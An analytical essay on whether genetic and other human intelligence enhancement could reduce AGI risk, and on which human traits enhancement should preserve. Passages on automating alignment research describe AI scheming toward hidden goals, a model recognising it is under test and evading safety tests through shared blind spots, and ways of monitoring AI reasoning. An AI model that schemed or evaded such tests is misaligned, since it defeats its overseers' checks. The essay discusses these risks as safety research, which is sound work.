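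Benson-Tilsen mainly argues that good outcomes are harder to achieve than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Making nuclear material melt down is easier than getting usable power from it. He thinks a harmful AGI is also much easier to build than a beneficial one, so people who want a beneficial one need more good ideas. They may also get only one attempt. Developers who don't care about safety can build a system, see it fall short and try again, but the first AGI that goes badly wrong might leave nobody to learn from it. People trying to prevent that can't rely on trial and error and have to work out more in advance, so extra brainpower should help them most.

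That last step is doubtful, because AGI of any kind is also a narrow target. Most arrangements of computer chips do nothing intelligent, and the people looking for one that does are short of ideas too.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that abundance would weaken the motive for building AGI. Its promoters promise cures, longer lives, cheap housing and better films. If millions of geniuses were already providing these, building AGI would seem less worth the risk, and companies would find it harder to justify in public. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* adds that the effect might begin earlier, once people could see that amplification was advancing quickly and going well. The argument is plausible for public opinion but weaker for developers, who would still want AGI because they could copy it cheaply and run it day and night.

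Smarter people inside the AI companies might also recognize the danger, just as someone who understands exponential growth can be alarmed by the first thousand cases of a pandemic. Benson-Tilsen expects that if nearly everyone who was clearly smarter and better informed about AI warned against AGI, other researchers would lose the morale to continue. He grants that very intelligent people can talk themselves into convenient beliefs. His argument also assumes that he is right about the danger, which leading AI researchers currently disagree about, and that greater intelligence would therefore lead people to share his view.

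### The reversal test

His shortest argument comes from *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006). Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to detect status quo bias, the error of judging an option better because it is already in place. One of their examples is a survey of Californian electricity customers, who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3% preferred their own service and 5.8% preferred the reliable one.

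The test applies to any quantity that can go up or down, such as average intelligence. It asks critics who think that raising average intelligence would do more harm than good whether lowering it would be an improvement. Most will say no. They are then claiming that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. A quantity that can vary widely has few local optima, so it would be a coincidence if humanity were already at one. The critics should therefore explain what makes the present level special.

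Sometimes there is a good reason to keep things as they are. The size of the human heart relative to the body is probably near its best value, because evolution would have removed worse ones. The United States may be right to keep miles and pounds, even if the metric system is better, because switching would be so expensive. Bostrom and Ord think neither argument works against raising intelligence. Life on the savanna made few demands on literacy or long abstract reasoning, so there was little selection for them, and a society would go through the transition only once but keep the gains. They answer the objection that enhancement is too risky by arguing that smarter people might prevent other disasters, such as pandemics.

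A second version, the double reversal test, is meant for critics who still worry about the downsides of change. In it, a poison enters the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy would raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and nearly everyone would want it. Years after they receive it, the poison starts to clear. If people do nothing, they will gradually end up smarter than they were at the start. Bostrom and Ord say that if people should not poison the water again to prevent this, there is a strong case for giving them the therapy even if no poison ever comes.

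Benson-Tilsen applies the test by arguing that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AGI, and that the present level of intelligence is not very likely to be the best one for reducing it. He concludes that more intelligence would probably reduce the risk, but says this isn't really a proof.

The first line is easier to reject than it looks. Bostrom and Ord ask about consequences overall, and hardly anyone wants humanity to be less intelligent overall. Benson-Tilsen asks about a single danger, which exists only because some people are clever enough to build AGI. A critic can say that a slightly less able humanity would take longer to build it, and would be safer from AI though worse off in most other ways. That critic isn't defending the status quo, so the test wouldn't reveal a bias toward it. Bostrom and Ord allow for such cases. They note that the philosopher Michael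 Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement, seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have today, so his view may pass the test.

Bostrom and Ord also say in a footnote that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak somewhere. Strong amplification would mean a rise of two to three standard deviations. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that Bostrom and Ord missed one way for a critic to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

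### Which work would speed up most

In a second essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists every reason he can think of that amplification might make AGI more dangerous. He doesn't believe many of them as stated, but some make him hesitate. He assumes everyone would have access to the technology, because reserving it for people of good character would be impractical and unjust. The question is then which kinds of work would gain most from a general rise in ability.

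Theoretical research towards AGI might gain the most from smarter humans, because its main obstacle is difficult ideas. It is also hard to regulate, since people can do it on home computers. The large training runs at AI companies depend more on money and hardware, but those companies can offer the most able recruits high salaries and prestige. Regulation might gain the least, because it requires explaining the danger to voters and legislators, who need time to understand it and then negotiate. Enhancing embryos won't speed this up, since nearly all of those people have already been born.

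Alignment research needs ideas too, but Benson-Tilsen lists several reasons why it might make poorer use of them than capabilities research does. Capabilities researchers can run many experiments and see at once which ones worked, but the most important alignment problems may appear only in a real AGI, so there is less to experiment on. A new training method can be combined with many existing systems, while a typical advance in alignment is a proof that some approach can't work, which narrows the search but gives researchers nothing to build on. Newcomers have to learn most of these dead ends before starting, so adding people helps less. He also suspects that alignment work takes patience and humility, which IQ predicts less well than it predicts technical skill.

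Even an equal boost to AGI development and alignment research wouldn't help. Suppose AGI is 30 years away and a solution to alignment is 60. If amplification doubles the speed of both, AGI arrives in 15 years and the solution in 30. The solution still comes after AGI, and regulators who work no faster than before have 15 fewer years to prepare.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by requiring the race to stop first. Training runs would be banned during the pause, so enhanced people couldn't speed them up. But a pause would be much harder to enforce against theorists working on home computers, and the enhanced generation would include more people capable of that work. The pause would therefore have to last until they grew up, and become stricter once they did.

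A modest enhancement could help alignment research less, relative to capabilities research, than a strong one would. Benson-Tilsen argues that alignment research benefits mainly from a few extraordinary people, while capabilities research can also use a larger number of very bright ones. A five-point rise in average IQ, roughly what embryo selection could soon offer, would nearly triple the share of people above 145, from about 0.14% to 0.38%, without producing many beyond Einstein's level.

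### Ability without wisdom

The most general argument in the second essay is that amplification might upset the balance of a person's traits by adding ability without judgment. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The child would do little damage if it also gained an adult's self-control, but otherwise the result would be disastrous. Amplification carries this risk because people can only select for traits they can measure, and they have IQ tests but no test of wisdom. A commenter on the essay thinks this is the strongest objection.

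The analogy assumes that intelligence and wisdom are independent, as strength and self-control are in the story. In his first essay, Benson-Tilsen describes wisdom as partly a hard thinking task that intelligence helps with. Wisdom could be partly independent of intelligence and still benefit from it. If wisdom had a correlation of 0.3 with IQ, and greater intelligence were the cause, raising IQ by two standard deviations would raise wisdom by 0.6 standard deviations. People would be wiser, but their intelligence would have grown much more than their wisdom.

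He also answers the reversal test directly. Laws, schools, inspectors and professional norms have developed around people of roughly the present ability. If they work best for such people, the present level is a peak because society has adapted to it, not by coincidence. Less able people would run these institutions badly, and after a sudden increase in ability the institutions would struggle to understand what the ablest people were doing, to persuade them, or to notice when they were lying.

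Bostrom and Ord would call this a transition cost, which society bears only once. That is normally a good reply, but even a one-time disruption can be fatal if somebody builds an unaligned AGI during it. The story about the poisoned water doesn't resolve this problem either, because in it the whole population recovers slowly and together, whereas real enhancement would produce a minority of very able young people among unenhanced adults.

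Still, the argument from adaptation is a stronger objection to sudden change than to enhancement itself. It also relies on present institutions being able to control dangerous technology. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the present course leads to extinction, those institutions are already failing and there is less to lose by disrupting them.

Readers of the second essay also argued about whether intelligence brings strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them. One commenter estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 (later estimates in the discussion ranged from 1 million to 7.5 million) and that almost none of them are doing anything about existential risk from AI. Ten years ago they might never have thought about AI, the commenter said, but that no longer excuses them. The commenter concluded that strategic competence depends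 surprisingly little on intelligence, so more geniuses wouldn't give humanity the competence it lacks and might create harder problems.

Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking this through, but guessed that strategic competence requires high intelligence together with other traits that nobody has identified. More intelligence would greatly help people who have those traits. In people who don't, it could partly make up for the lack, but inefficiently, as when someone without natural empathy works out what others feel through deliberate effort.

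The commenter's figures show less than they seem to. Suppose 3,000 people work on AI safety and one in ten of them has an IQ above 145. Then only about one in 37,000 people with an IQ that high works on it, which is indeed almost none. But the rate among everyone else is about one in three million, so the very intelligent would be some 80 times more likely to do this work. They may be just as over-represented among people making AI more powerful, and comparing the two groups matters more than either number alone.

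### Having AI do the research

The main rival plan is to have AI do the alignment research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a version of it in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He proposes aiming first for AI that can safely do such research at least as well as the best human experts. This goal can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence would meet it. Reaching it would also make the rest of the work much faster.

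Carlsmith treats "enhanced human labor" as a fallback. Its main attraction is that enhanced people might have human values without anyone having to work out how to instil them. The biggest problem is that it would be slow, because the technology would take a long time to develop and everyone except uploads would still think at biological speed. He supports careful work on enhancement but thinks relying on it is unwise, because most versions need a long pause in AI development and he doubts that governments will deliver one.

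The two plans can also be combined. *AI for AI safety* includes helping to develop enhanced human labour among the uses of AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that carefully targeted AI for biotechnology might speed up human enhancement.

Yudkowsky and Soares object to handing alignment itself over to AI. They argue that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be dangerous, and that people would have no way to check its answer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute develop the second point in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They set aside scheming, where an AI covertly pursues a hidden goal, and argue that even an honest AI could help convince its developers that a dangerous successor was safe.

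They reason that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over if it had the chance, so researchers must rely on proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. People make systematic errors in these judgments, and training an AI to win human approval will remove only the mistakes that reviewers notice. An AI may also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. In one of their examples, an AI names a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can tell that it is being tested.

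Combining the evidence is another source of error. Suppose five safety tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous AI. The chance that all five pass it is one in 100,000 if the tests are independent, but one in ten if they all share one blind spot. Copies of a single AI are likely to share blind spots because they have the same training.

Carlsmith is more hopeful because much alignment research resembles ordinary science, where experiments can expose mistakes. He would automate that part first and use it to develop better ways to check the rest. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* warns that capabilities research may be easier to automate, since developers can measure it by revenue and recover from failures.

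Like AIs, enhanced researchers might produce arguments that nobody else could follow or check, and governments would have to take their word that a superintelligence was safe. Their errors would probably look more familiar than an AI's, and they would think less alike than copies of one model. But Benson-Tilsen warns that an early group of enhanced people could form a close community and come to share mistakes.

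### Evidence that would help decide

Researchers could study some of these disputes now. They could follow people who scored exceptionally well on tests as teenagers and count how many go on to work on making AI more powerful and how many on making it safer. If the share choosing safety rose with ability, that would support Benson-Tilsen's hope that smarter researchers would see the danger. If it stayed flat or fell, safety would have to come almost entirely from the pause. Researchers could also check whether the most able scientists are better calibrated, by recording how confident they are in their ideas before anyone tests them.

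Carlsmith suggests experiments that bear on the rival plan. One is to plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot them unaided, and see whether they can with an AI's help. Another is to keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach them. If people can learn to check work beyond their own ability, there is less need to wait for enhanced researchers, but repeated failures would strengthen the case for both a long pause and enhancement.

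Studies of living people can't show how well calibrated someone smarter than Einstein would be. The first enhanced researchers would have to show that they were well calibrated on hard problems whose answers other people already knew but kept from them, before anyone relied on their judgment about a superintelligence.

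## Which human traits would have to be kept?

Enhancement could help make AI safe but still leave the world worse if enhanced people lost the traits that made the effort worthwhile. Anyone planning it would need to know which traits to keep. There are five main answers, and an enhancement that is harmless according to one can be disastrous according to another.

### Consciousness and enjoyment

At minimum, an enhanced person would have to remain conscious. If an upgrade leaves someone with no experiences at all, it doesn't benefit them, whatever they go on to achieve. Drugs and embryo selection don't threaten consciousness, but uploading might, and so might a device that took over most of the brain's work. The loss would be hard to detect, because a simulation with no experiences could still report that it felt fine.

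Consciousness alone is too low a standard, because a mind in permanent terror would meet it, and so would one that spends a thousand years enjoying a single unchanging sensation.

A longer list adds the activities people enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, love, play, art and friendship. The test is whether someone would keep doing an activity after it stopped being useful. A man who jokes with his brother would probably continue even if he gained nothing from it, unlike a salesman who jokes only to win customers. Bostrom calls a being that keeps both consciousness and such activities a eudaemonic agent. Competition might make these activities a disadvantage, but they could be worth keeping anyway.

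In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom tries to show that these traits could survive even a very large upgrade. He describes someone who first becomes healthier, clearer-headed and wittier, hears structure in music that they used to miss, and feels more affection for the people they love. Instead of watching four hours of television a day, they play in a jazz band and work on a first novel. By their 170th birthday they listen to music that is to Mozart "what Mozart is to bad Muzak", and play a game with friends that combines dance, humour and virtual reality with faculties nobody has today. This person still has nearly all the traits on the list, and has them to a greater degree.

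Early in the story, this person stops spending weekends in the pub talking about football with old friends, and finds new friends who discuss more important things. Bostrom counts this as part of an improvement "by any reasonable criteria". The person still has friends but has apparently lost the old ones, who might not agree that this is an improvement.

### Kindness

A person could be funny, musical and fond of games but still be a tyrant, so some people would put moral dispositions, such as empathy and fairness, at the top of the list. The test is how enhanced people treat those who can neither help nor harm them, which may be the position of most unenhanced people. Bostrom's character passes, helping people in trouble and campaigning for political prisoners, but only because Bostrom wrote the character that way. Engineering such a character in a real person would be harder, if anyone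 could do it at all.

In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) sees no duty to remain human, but says that enhancement should at least not undermine the empathy people spontaneously feel for each other. He warns that without such empathy between humans and posthumans, cooperation could break down and civil strife might follow.

### Human nature as a package

Any list of traits might leave out something essential, and Yudkowsky has argued that a single missing value could ruin the rest. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama would avoid this problem by keeping human nature whole. He calls the essence that all people share Factor X. A review of his book in The Christian Century lists the components of Factor X as reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions, and criticizes the omission of faith, hope and love, though the emotions presumably include love.

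Fukuyama argues in *Transhumanism* (2004) that people's good traits depend on their bad ones. Without aggression they couldn't defend themselves, without feelings of exclusivity they wouldn't be loyal to those close to them, and "if we never felt jealousy, we would also never feel love". He concludes that changing one key trait would change others, with results nobody can foresee. He also thinks equal rights rest on a belief in a shared essence that outweighs differences in skin colour, beauty and intelligence, so altering that essence would put those rights in doubt. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* replies that posthumans could have dignity too.

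Almost any deliberate change to human nature fails Fukuyama's test. In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama (2002) wants to steer technology towards aims that are "clearly therapeutic" and away from redesigning people. In *Sorry Our Souls Just Died*, Fukuyama (2002) expects the harm to be easy to miss because it comes with a benefit. People might live longer but with weaker minds, or get relief from depression but lose creativity.

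In These Times' *All Too Human* is too quick to turn his argument against him and conclude that there is little to fear. It reasons that if genes are so entangled, engineers won't get far with complex traits like memory or competitiveness. But modern meat chickens show that a trait can be easy to increase and hard to increase safely, and a clinic that measured only IQ might not notice the damage for decades.

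Still, Fukuyama gives no evidence for his link between jealousy and love. If he were right, the least jealous people should also be the least loving, which psychologists could check. Some links between traits do look unavoidable. Bostrom admits, for example, that nobody can have both habits that are hard to break and the power to break any habit easily.

The master's thesis *From Humanity to Posthumanity* (Falao, 2016) raises a different difficulty. If some suffering makes people better, someone has to know how much is enough, and Fukuyama presumably wouldn't want to spread more disease to improve people's characters. This argument applies the reversal test to pain.

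The philosopher Allen Buchanan, whom Blackford quotes, points out that people can judge human nature to be a mixture of good and bad, so they must have a standard of goodness that is partly independent of it. Buchanan sees nothing wrong with changing the bad parts if that doesn't endanger the good ones. Fukuyama doubts that people can do this. Much of this dispute is therefore about facts, and evidence on how traits affect each other would help settle it.

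### Ties to present human experience

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts what he calls moderate enhancement, which raises people's abilities to levels within or close to current human limits. He rejects radical enhancement, which would go far beyond them. His examples of those limits are Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and Jeanne Calment's 122-year lifespan.

His reason is a view he calls species-relativism, which holds that members of one species may properly value experiences and ways of life that have no value for members of another. The blog post *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) sets out the argument as follows. People should promote what they value. Radical enhancement may create beings who aren't human and whose lives may lack what humans value. So people shouldn't pursue radical enhancement.

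Agar appeals to the precautionary principle to get from the claim that enhancement may have a very bad outcome to the claim that people shouldn't pursue it. Under this principle, defenders of enhancement have to show that the outcome won't happen. According to the post, the principle is only a template, and Agar still has to say how bad the outcome must be, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what people should do in response.

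Agar's greatest fear is that people would lose touch with one another and with themselves. Someone whose intelligence rose enormously might stop caring about the projects they had built their life around. Parents might not understand their children's achievements, and he thinks they would refuse to enhance a child radically for the same reason that they don't give the child to a richer family. Sports fans would lose interest in athletes they couldn't identify with. He notes that people watch 1,500-metre runners even though a car covers the distance faster. Agar would accept an enhancement if people before and after it could still understand and care about each other's lives.

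Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, doubts Bostrom's assumption that posthumans would still enjoy chess and quantum physics. Humans are closely related to chimpanzees, but few humans get much enjoyment from picking lice out of each other's hair.

The idea of a species adds little to this argument. Agar defines a species by who breeds with whom, and expects radical enhancement to create a barrier to interbreeding. Blackford answers that this barrier would be mostly psychological, and perhaps no greater than existing ones between cultures and classes. The losses Agar describes could also happen to people who still had children with ordinary humans. Falao adds that fans enjoy horse and dog racing without identifying with the animals, and that parents who enhanced their children would probably enhance themselves too. But embryo selection can't change the parents, so they would stay as they were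 while their children surpassed them.

### Whose values count?

Falao's main objection is that Agar argues in a circle. Agar tells people to stay human because posthuman lives would lack what humans value, but only someone already committed to staying human would judge by human values alone. A posthuman could use the same reasoning to argue that being posthuman is better, and humans' ancestors could have used it to reject becoming human.

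The charge isn't quite fair, because Agar has another premise. Falao describes a 2007 exchange in which Agar told Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes that some values are local, meaning that they depend on who is judging. Parents value their own child above other children, even cleverer ones, and humans may favour human life in the same way. A critic can reject this partiality, but the argument from it doesn't assume its conclusion. Posthumans could be partial to their own way of life without contradicting Agar, just as two sets of parents can each prefer their own child. However, partiality doesn't show that human life should stay as it is, since parents who love a child usually want the child to grow up.

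Bostrom replies that some possible posthuman lives would be better by standards people already hold, and that most people alive today could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way. Agar names the elimination of horrible diseases as a universal value, one that holds whoever is judging. Bostrom answers that people who achieved it would live for about a thousand years, so realizing this ordinary human value would require posthuman lives.

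Bostrom uses Lewis's test to argue that people may already value posthuman pleasures they don't yet know. Agar has a better answer to this, which is that getting to know something fully can also make people stop valuing it. Someone may think they love Wagner's *Ring* after hearing two minutes of it in *Apocalypse Now*, then change their mind over the full fifteen hours. Posthumans might find the best human music just as dull. Agar sees nothing wrong with that, but he doesn't think humans should adopt the posthumans' opinion.

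Bostrom also considers the idea that nothing benefits from becoming a different kind of thing. Shores (2009), in *Will becoming posthuman be like becoming a new species?*, quotes his example that it "would not be good for a clover to grow into a rhododendron". But people, unlike clovers, have wishes and are often frustrated by their limits. Blackford suggests that the desire to change may itself be part of human nature.

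Agar accepts that humans could eventually become something else, provided the change took many generations and nobody lost touch with their children or their former self. He objects mainly to rapid change. A generation 30 to 50 IQ points above its parents might just pass his test, because most of its members would still be within the existing human range. A plan to keep pace with machines would fail the test because it would need radical changes soon.

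### A level, a form or a choice

Keeping a trait can mean holding it at its present level, so that humour, for example, stays about as common and varied as it is now. It can also mean keeping the trait in some form, in which case posthumans could have jokes that no ordinary human would get. Or it can mean leaving people free to change the trait or give it up.

The present level of a trait makes more sense as a minimum than as a maximum. People already differ, and a short-tempered man who became as patient as his sister would gain something without leaving the human range. A minimum matters especially for empathy, because other people would be harmed most by its loss. Keeping a trait "in some form" is too weak a standard, since someone who almost never found anything funny would still have kept a sense of humor. Anyone who adopts that standard has to say how much of the trait is enough.

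*Our Posthuman Future* opposes the case for freedom, which it describes as the view that humans have no fixed characteristics except a general ability to choose what they want to be. Bostrom thinks people may not know which parts of themselves they would give up until they know the options better, and recommends exploring in small steps. Blackford also wants small steps. Someone training as a doctor can look at existing doctors to see roughly how the training will change them, but the first radically enhanced people would have no such examples.

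A person who gave up curiosity would be unlikely to wonder whether that had been a mistake. Protecting the freedom to change back would therefore require either an unaltered person to review the results or changes that wear off unless the person renews them. Freedom to choose would not protect a child altered as an embryo, because the parents would make the choice.

### Traits people could do without

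Cruelty, in the sense of enjoying someone else's pain, is the clearest candidate for removal. In a 1997 book that Blackford discusses, LeRoy Walters and Julie Gage Palmer say they are dissatisfied with human violence and would like to moderate it, without hoping for moral perfection. Blackford reasonably argues that a person can dislike one human motive without hating the human condition. He is answering Peter Berkowitz, who saw hatred of humanity in Nietzsche's wish to get beyond revenge.

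Fukuyama's point about self-defence applies to aggression but hardly to cruelty, since soldiers can fight without enjoying the enemy's pain. Anger is a less clear case, because it often moves people to object to injustice. Bostrom's improved person keeps it for occasions that justify it. Grief is harder still to judge, because it does the griever little obvious good, yet many people would think less of a father who took a pill to feel nothing at his daughter's funeral. They may suspect that he had never loved her much. If so, they object to losing grief because they value love, which gives some support to Fukuyama's claim that traits come as a package.

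Losing a trait can also help the person who had it but hurt others. An anxious engineer might be happier without her anxiety, but the people who use her bridges might be less safe.

### What people say they would change

Many people would most like to be less anxious. Reynolds (2020), in *When deciding how to improve our personalities*, describes a study in which the psychologists Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin asked 800 people in two groups how they wanted to change. In one group, 48% put becoming less anxious among their top three goals, and 44% put becoming less depressed. Only 9% chose becoming more compassionate, and 3% becoming more moral in general. Friends who knew the participants well mostly chose similar goals for them.

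People are also choosy about what they would take a drug for. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, ran four studies with young, healthy people. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance a trait they considered fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than a less fundamental one, such as concentration. The blog post *Improved Cores Unwanted* picks out these examples from the results:

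| Few people wanted to improve | More people wanted to improve |
|---|---|
| Empathy | Rote memory |
| Self-confidence | Mathematical ability |
| Self-control | Wakefulness |

The question was about gaining more of a trait, so we can't infer from the answers that people treasure empathy and that it therefore deserves the most protection. Someone who doesn't want more empathy might be horrified at the thought of losing what they have, or might not care.

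People's reluctance to change fundamental traits also depended on wording. When advertisements described a drug as enabling people's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, more people were interested in changing a fundamental trait, and the preference for changing less fundamental ones disappeared. The wording of an advertisement doesn't change how valuable a trait is. A trait can also be central to someone's identity without being good, as with a bully who is proud of being feared.

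People may also see no need for moral improvement because they overrate their own morality. Reynolds cites earlier research in which people often believed they were more honest and trustworthy than others. Sun and Goodwin don't think this fully explains their results. They also suspect self-interest, since becoming more moral may not help a person right away, as becoming less depressed does.

Hypothetical questions can also produce inconsistent answers. Bostrom cites a survey in which 27% of people said they would like to live to at least 100. Later, 64% said that reaching that age would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and a life without smoking, alcohol or stress.

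Other refusals are firmer. Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, described one imaginary technology to each of 5,556 Americans and varied the details at random. About 53% said they would adopt it. Presenting the same change as an enhancement rather than as a way to restore a lost ability reduced adoption by about five percentage points, as much as severe side effects did. When the technology promised better health or productivity, about 28% refused it at any level of benefit. They mentioned moral boundaries and human nature far more often than adopters did. Views like Fukuyama's evidently have many supporters, though that doesn't make them correct. Most of those who refused didn't want to ban enhancement for others.

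The surveys are more useful as a guide to what people would buy. If customers want better memory and wakefulness but not more empathy, a free market in enhancement would make people more able but no kinder. Their purchases would then produce the ability without wisdom that Benson-Tilsen worries about.

### A conservative case for enhancement

People who refuse enhancement may change anyway, because AI is changing how they live. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Experts' views on being human in 2035* (2025), from Elon University, asked 301 experts how living with advanced AI would affect twelve human traits by 2035. More of them expected harm than improvement for nine of the twelve. These are eight of the results:

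| Trait | Mostly negative change | Mostly positive change |
|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional intelligence | 50% | 14% |
| Willingness to think deeply | 50% | 21% |
| Empathy and moral judgment | 45% | 12% |
| Ability to act independently | 44% | 29% |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 39% | 18% |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 30% | 40% |
| Innovative thinking and creativity | 30% | 39% |
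| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 29% | 42% |

*The remaining experts expected an even mixture or little change, or gave no answer.*

Pamela Wisniewski of Vanderbilt University told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that AI is useful for tasks people have already mastered, but that children who let it summarise texts before they can do so themselves lose a chance to learn to think critically. The public is more pessimistic than the experts. *Public views on being human in 2035*, SSRS's July 2025 survey of 1,005 American adults, found that people expected more harm than good for all twelve traits. These are opinions about the future, not measurements of an actual loss of empathy or curiosity.

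If the pessimists are even roughly right, someone who wants to preserve present values has a reason to favour enhancement. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended the conservative principle that people have reason to keep something they value even if they could exchange it for something better. For example, a woman who loves her dog might refuse to swap him for another, even if she were guaranteed to love the other dog more. Cohen thought this principle counted against enhancement, but it applies to every threat to existing values, and automation may be a bigger threat than biomedical enhancement.

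A surgeon might spend her life mastering precise movements, only for her hospital to replace her with robots that are steadier and never tire. Patients may do better, but she would lose the work that gave her life much of its meaning. If the hospital instead paid for drugs that steadied her hands and sharpened her concentration, it might improve its surgery and keep her.

A similar argument applies to government. The Massachusetts Registry of Motor Vehicles used facial recognition to search drivers' photographs for false identities. When the system found a suspicious match, it automatically issued a letter cancelling the driver's licence. Officials with sharper eyesight and memory would need such systems less, and citizens with better reasoning could more easily understand and challenge them. In private life, people value achievements that come from their own effort, and they lose these if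 a machine does the work.

A conservative could oppose both automation and enhancement. That would preserve more, but it may not be feasible when so many companies and governments want automation. Enhancement also threatens some existing values. Michael Sandel values gratitude for unchosen talents, and people might lose that gratitude if they could choose their talents. A conservative would have to weigh that loss against losing work and government that citizens can understand.

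The most serious objection is that automation is moving much faster than enhancement. A defender of the conservative argument can answer that the danger makes better enhancements more urgent. That is a reason to fund the research, but it doesn't help a surgeon whose hospital is buying robots now, because no enhancement can yet make her hands as steady as a robot's. The hospital could, however, decide this year to keep her.

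## Would enhanced people still be good?

Enhancing people instead of replacing them with machines preserves what others value only if the enhanced people remain good, which roughly means staying honest, fair, and kind to people less able than themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that they would in *Why would making humans smarter help?* They write that humans come "pre-aligned", because even the smartest share everyone else's basic concern for others, and that modestly smarter people would keep the same brain architecture and emotions. An AI trained to sound human might have quite different motives. They accept that any powerful group is hard to keep honest and that people may reasonably fear a power grab, but they think the problem is manageable if the enhanced people start out visibly altruistic, become smarter only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution.

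The AI researcher Beren Millidge concluded that human intelligence amplification has "a deeper and more intractable alignment problem than AI alignment" (quoted in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to him on the forum LessWrong).

The two sides have different groups of enhanced people in mind. Millidge imagines an industry that produces millions of children a year, with IQs perhaps as high as 300, who soon run science and the economy. Yudkowsky and Soares want a team of researchers. But "modestly smarter" understates how much smarter that team would be, since they also want people a step or two beyond Einstein.

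### Millidge's reasons

Millidge's first concern is human selfishness. People want power, status and pleasure. Clever sociopaths plan betrayals and coups, and power tends to corrupt people who began with good intentions. This concern applies to any degree of enhancement. Psychopaths have human brains too, so human brain architecture doesn't guarantee a conscience.

The LessWrong reply argues that values probably change fairly smoothly as a mind and its upbringing change. Most people who grow up in today's societies think it very wrong to kill and wrong to steal, so slightly altered people in slightly altered societies should mostly think so too. This is a good argument for small changes, but it gets weaker as the changes get larger, and it is little help in predicting the values of rare individuals. Its author also accepts more than many readers would. If enhanced people formed their own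 state under a huge dome and killed everyone outside it, the author says, that would be very bad but still "a human future".

Millidge's next reason is that nobody can read a person's thoughts. AI developers can read much of a model's reasoning as text, or detect concepts in its internal activity, without the model noticing. Brain scanners pick up only rough signals of an image or a decision, and people know when they are being scanned. This gives AI a real but imperfect advantage. But societies have always had to manage without mind-reading. Auditors catch a fraudster by comparing what she says with bank records and other witnesses' accounts, which works as long as they can follow what she did. They would struggle with someone 45 IQ points above them unless some of the auditors were enhanced too, and no ordinary auditor could follow someone with an IQ of 300.

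Developers can also pause an AI, restore an earlier version, or test a new training method on a copy. Once they trust one version, they can use it everywhere, whereas every enhanced person would have to be aligned separately. Nobody could restore an earlier version of a person who turned out badly. Millidge asks what society would do if a tenth of a generation grew up to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. He thinks executing them, imprisoning them for life or forcibly re-educating them would each lead towards dystopia.

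However, variety can also protect people. Suppose each of a hundred enhanced researchers has an independent 1% chance of being a psychopath. The chance that the group includes at least one is 63%, but the chance that psychopaths form a majority is practically zero. Now suppose an AI with a 1% chance of being dangerous runs as a hundred copies. There is a 1% chance that all the copies are dangerous and a 99% chance that none are. The human group is safer than the AI if colleagues can contain one bad member, but not if one bad member could cause a catastrophe alone.

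A commenter on the LessWrong reply expects the other enhanced people to keep the psychopaths in check, and expects the psychopaths to want to solve AI alignment too. The calculation assumes that the researchers' flaws are independent, but they might not be if a clinic chose every embryo using the same faulty genetic score. The commenter suggests making different genetic edits in each person, so that mistakes don't all push in the same direction.

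Testing any genetic enhancement on people would also be slow. An AI company can train many models and compare them, but geneticists can't assign genomes to babies at random, and even if they could, they would have to wait 20 years to see what kind of adults the babies became. Millidge acknowledges that the delay has one benefit, because the first enhanced children would give everyone 10 to 20 years' warning. Their behaviour at school would be some evidence about their character, though they wouldn't yet have had any power to abuse.

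His point about missing data depends heavily on the size of the enhancement. In a representative genetic study of a million people, only about 30 would have an IQ above 160, and none would be near 300. Nobody could learn from such a study how genes affect character at that level. But if enhancement raised a child's IQ from 100 to 140, some 30 million living people would have an IQ at least as high, and psychologists can study whether those people are less kind than others. Yudkowsky and Soares want people smarter than Einstein for alignment research, and such people would have few or no living equivalents.

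Millidge's last reason is meant to counter the main advantage his opponents claim for humans. He argues that the morals people most want to pass on, such as fairness to strangers, come mainly from culture and language, while many innate drives are selfish. AI can learn morals from text, and language models already understand them well. But a psychopath can understand morality perfectly without caring about it. If Millidge is right about culture, his argument is also reassuring about enhanced children, who would learn morals from their families and schools as other children do. It would be less reassuring if they grew up mainly with each other.

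Most of Millidge's reasons show that enhanced people would be harder to control than AI, not that they would be more likely to need controlling. Yudkowsky and Soares have the better case if enhancement stays within the existing human range, because millions of people with such abilities already live among everyone else without disaster. Millidge has the better case if enhancement produces a rapidly growing population with IQs of 300.

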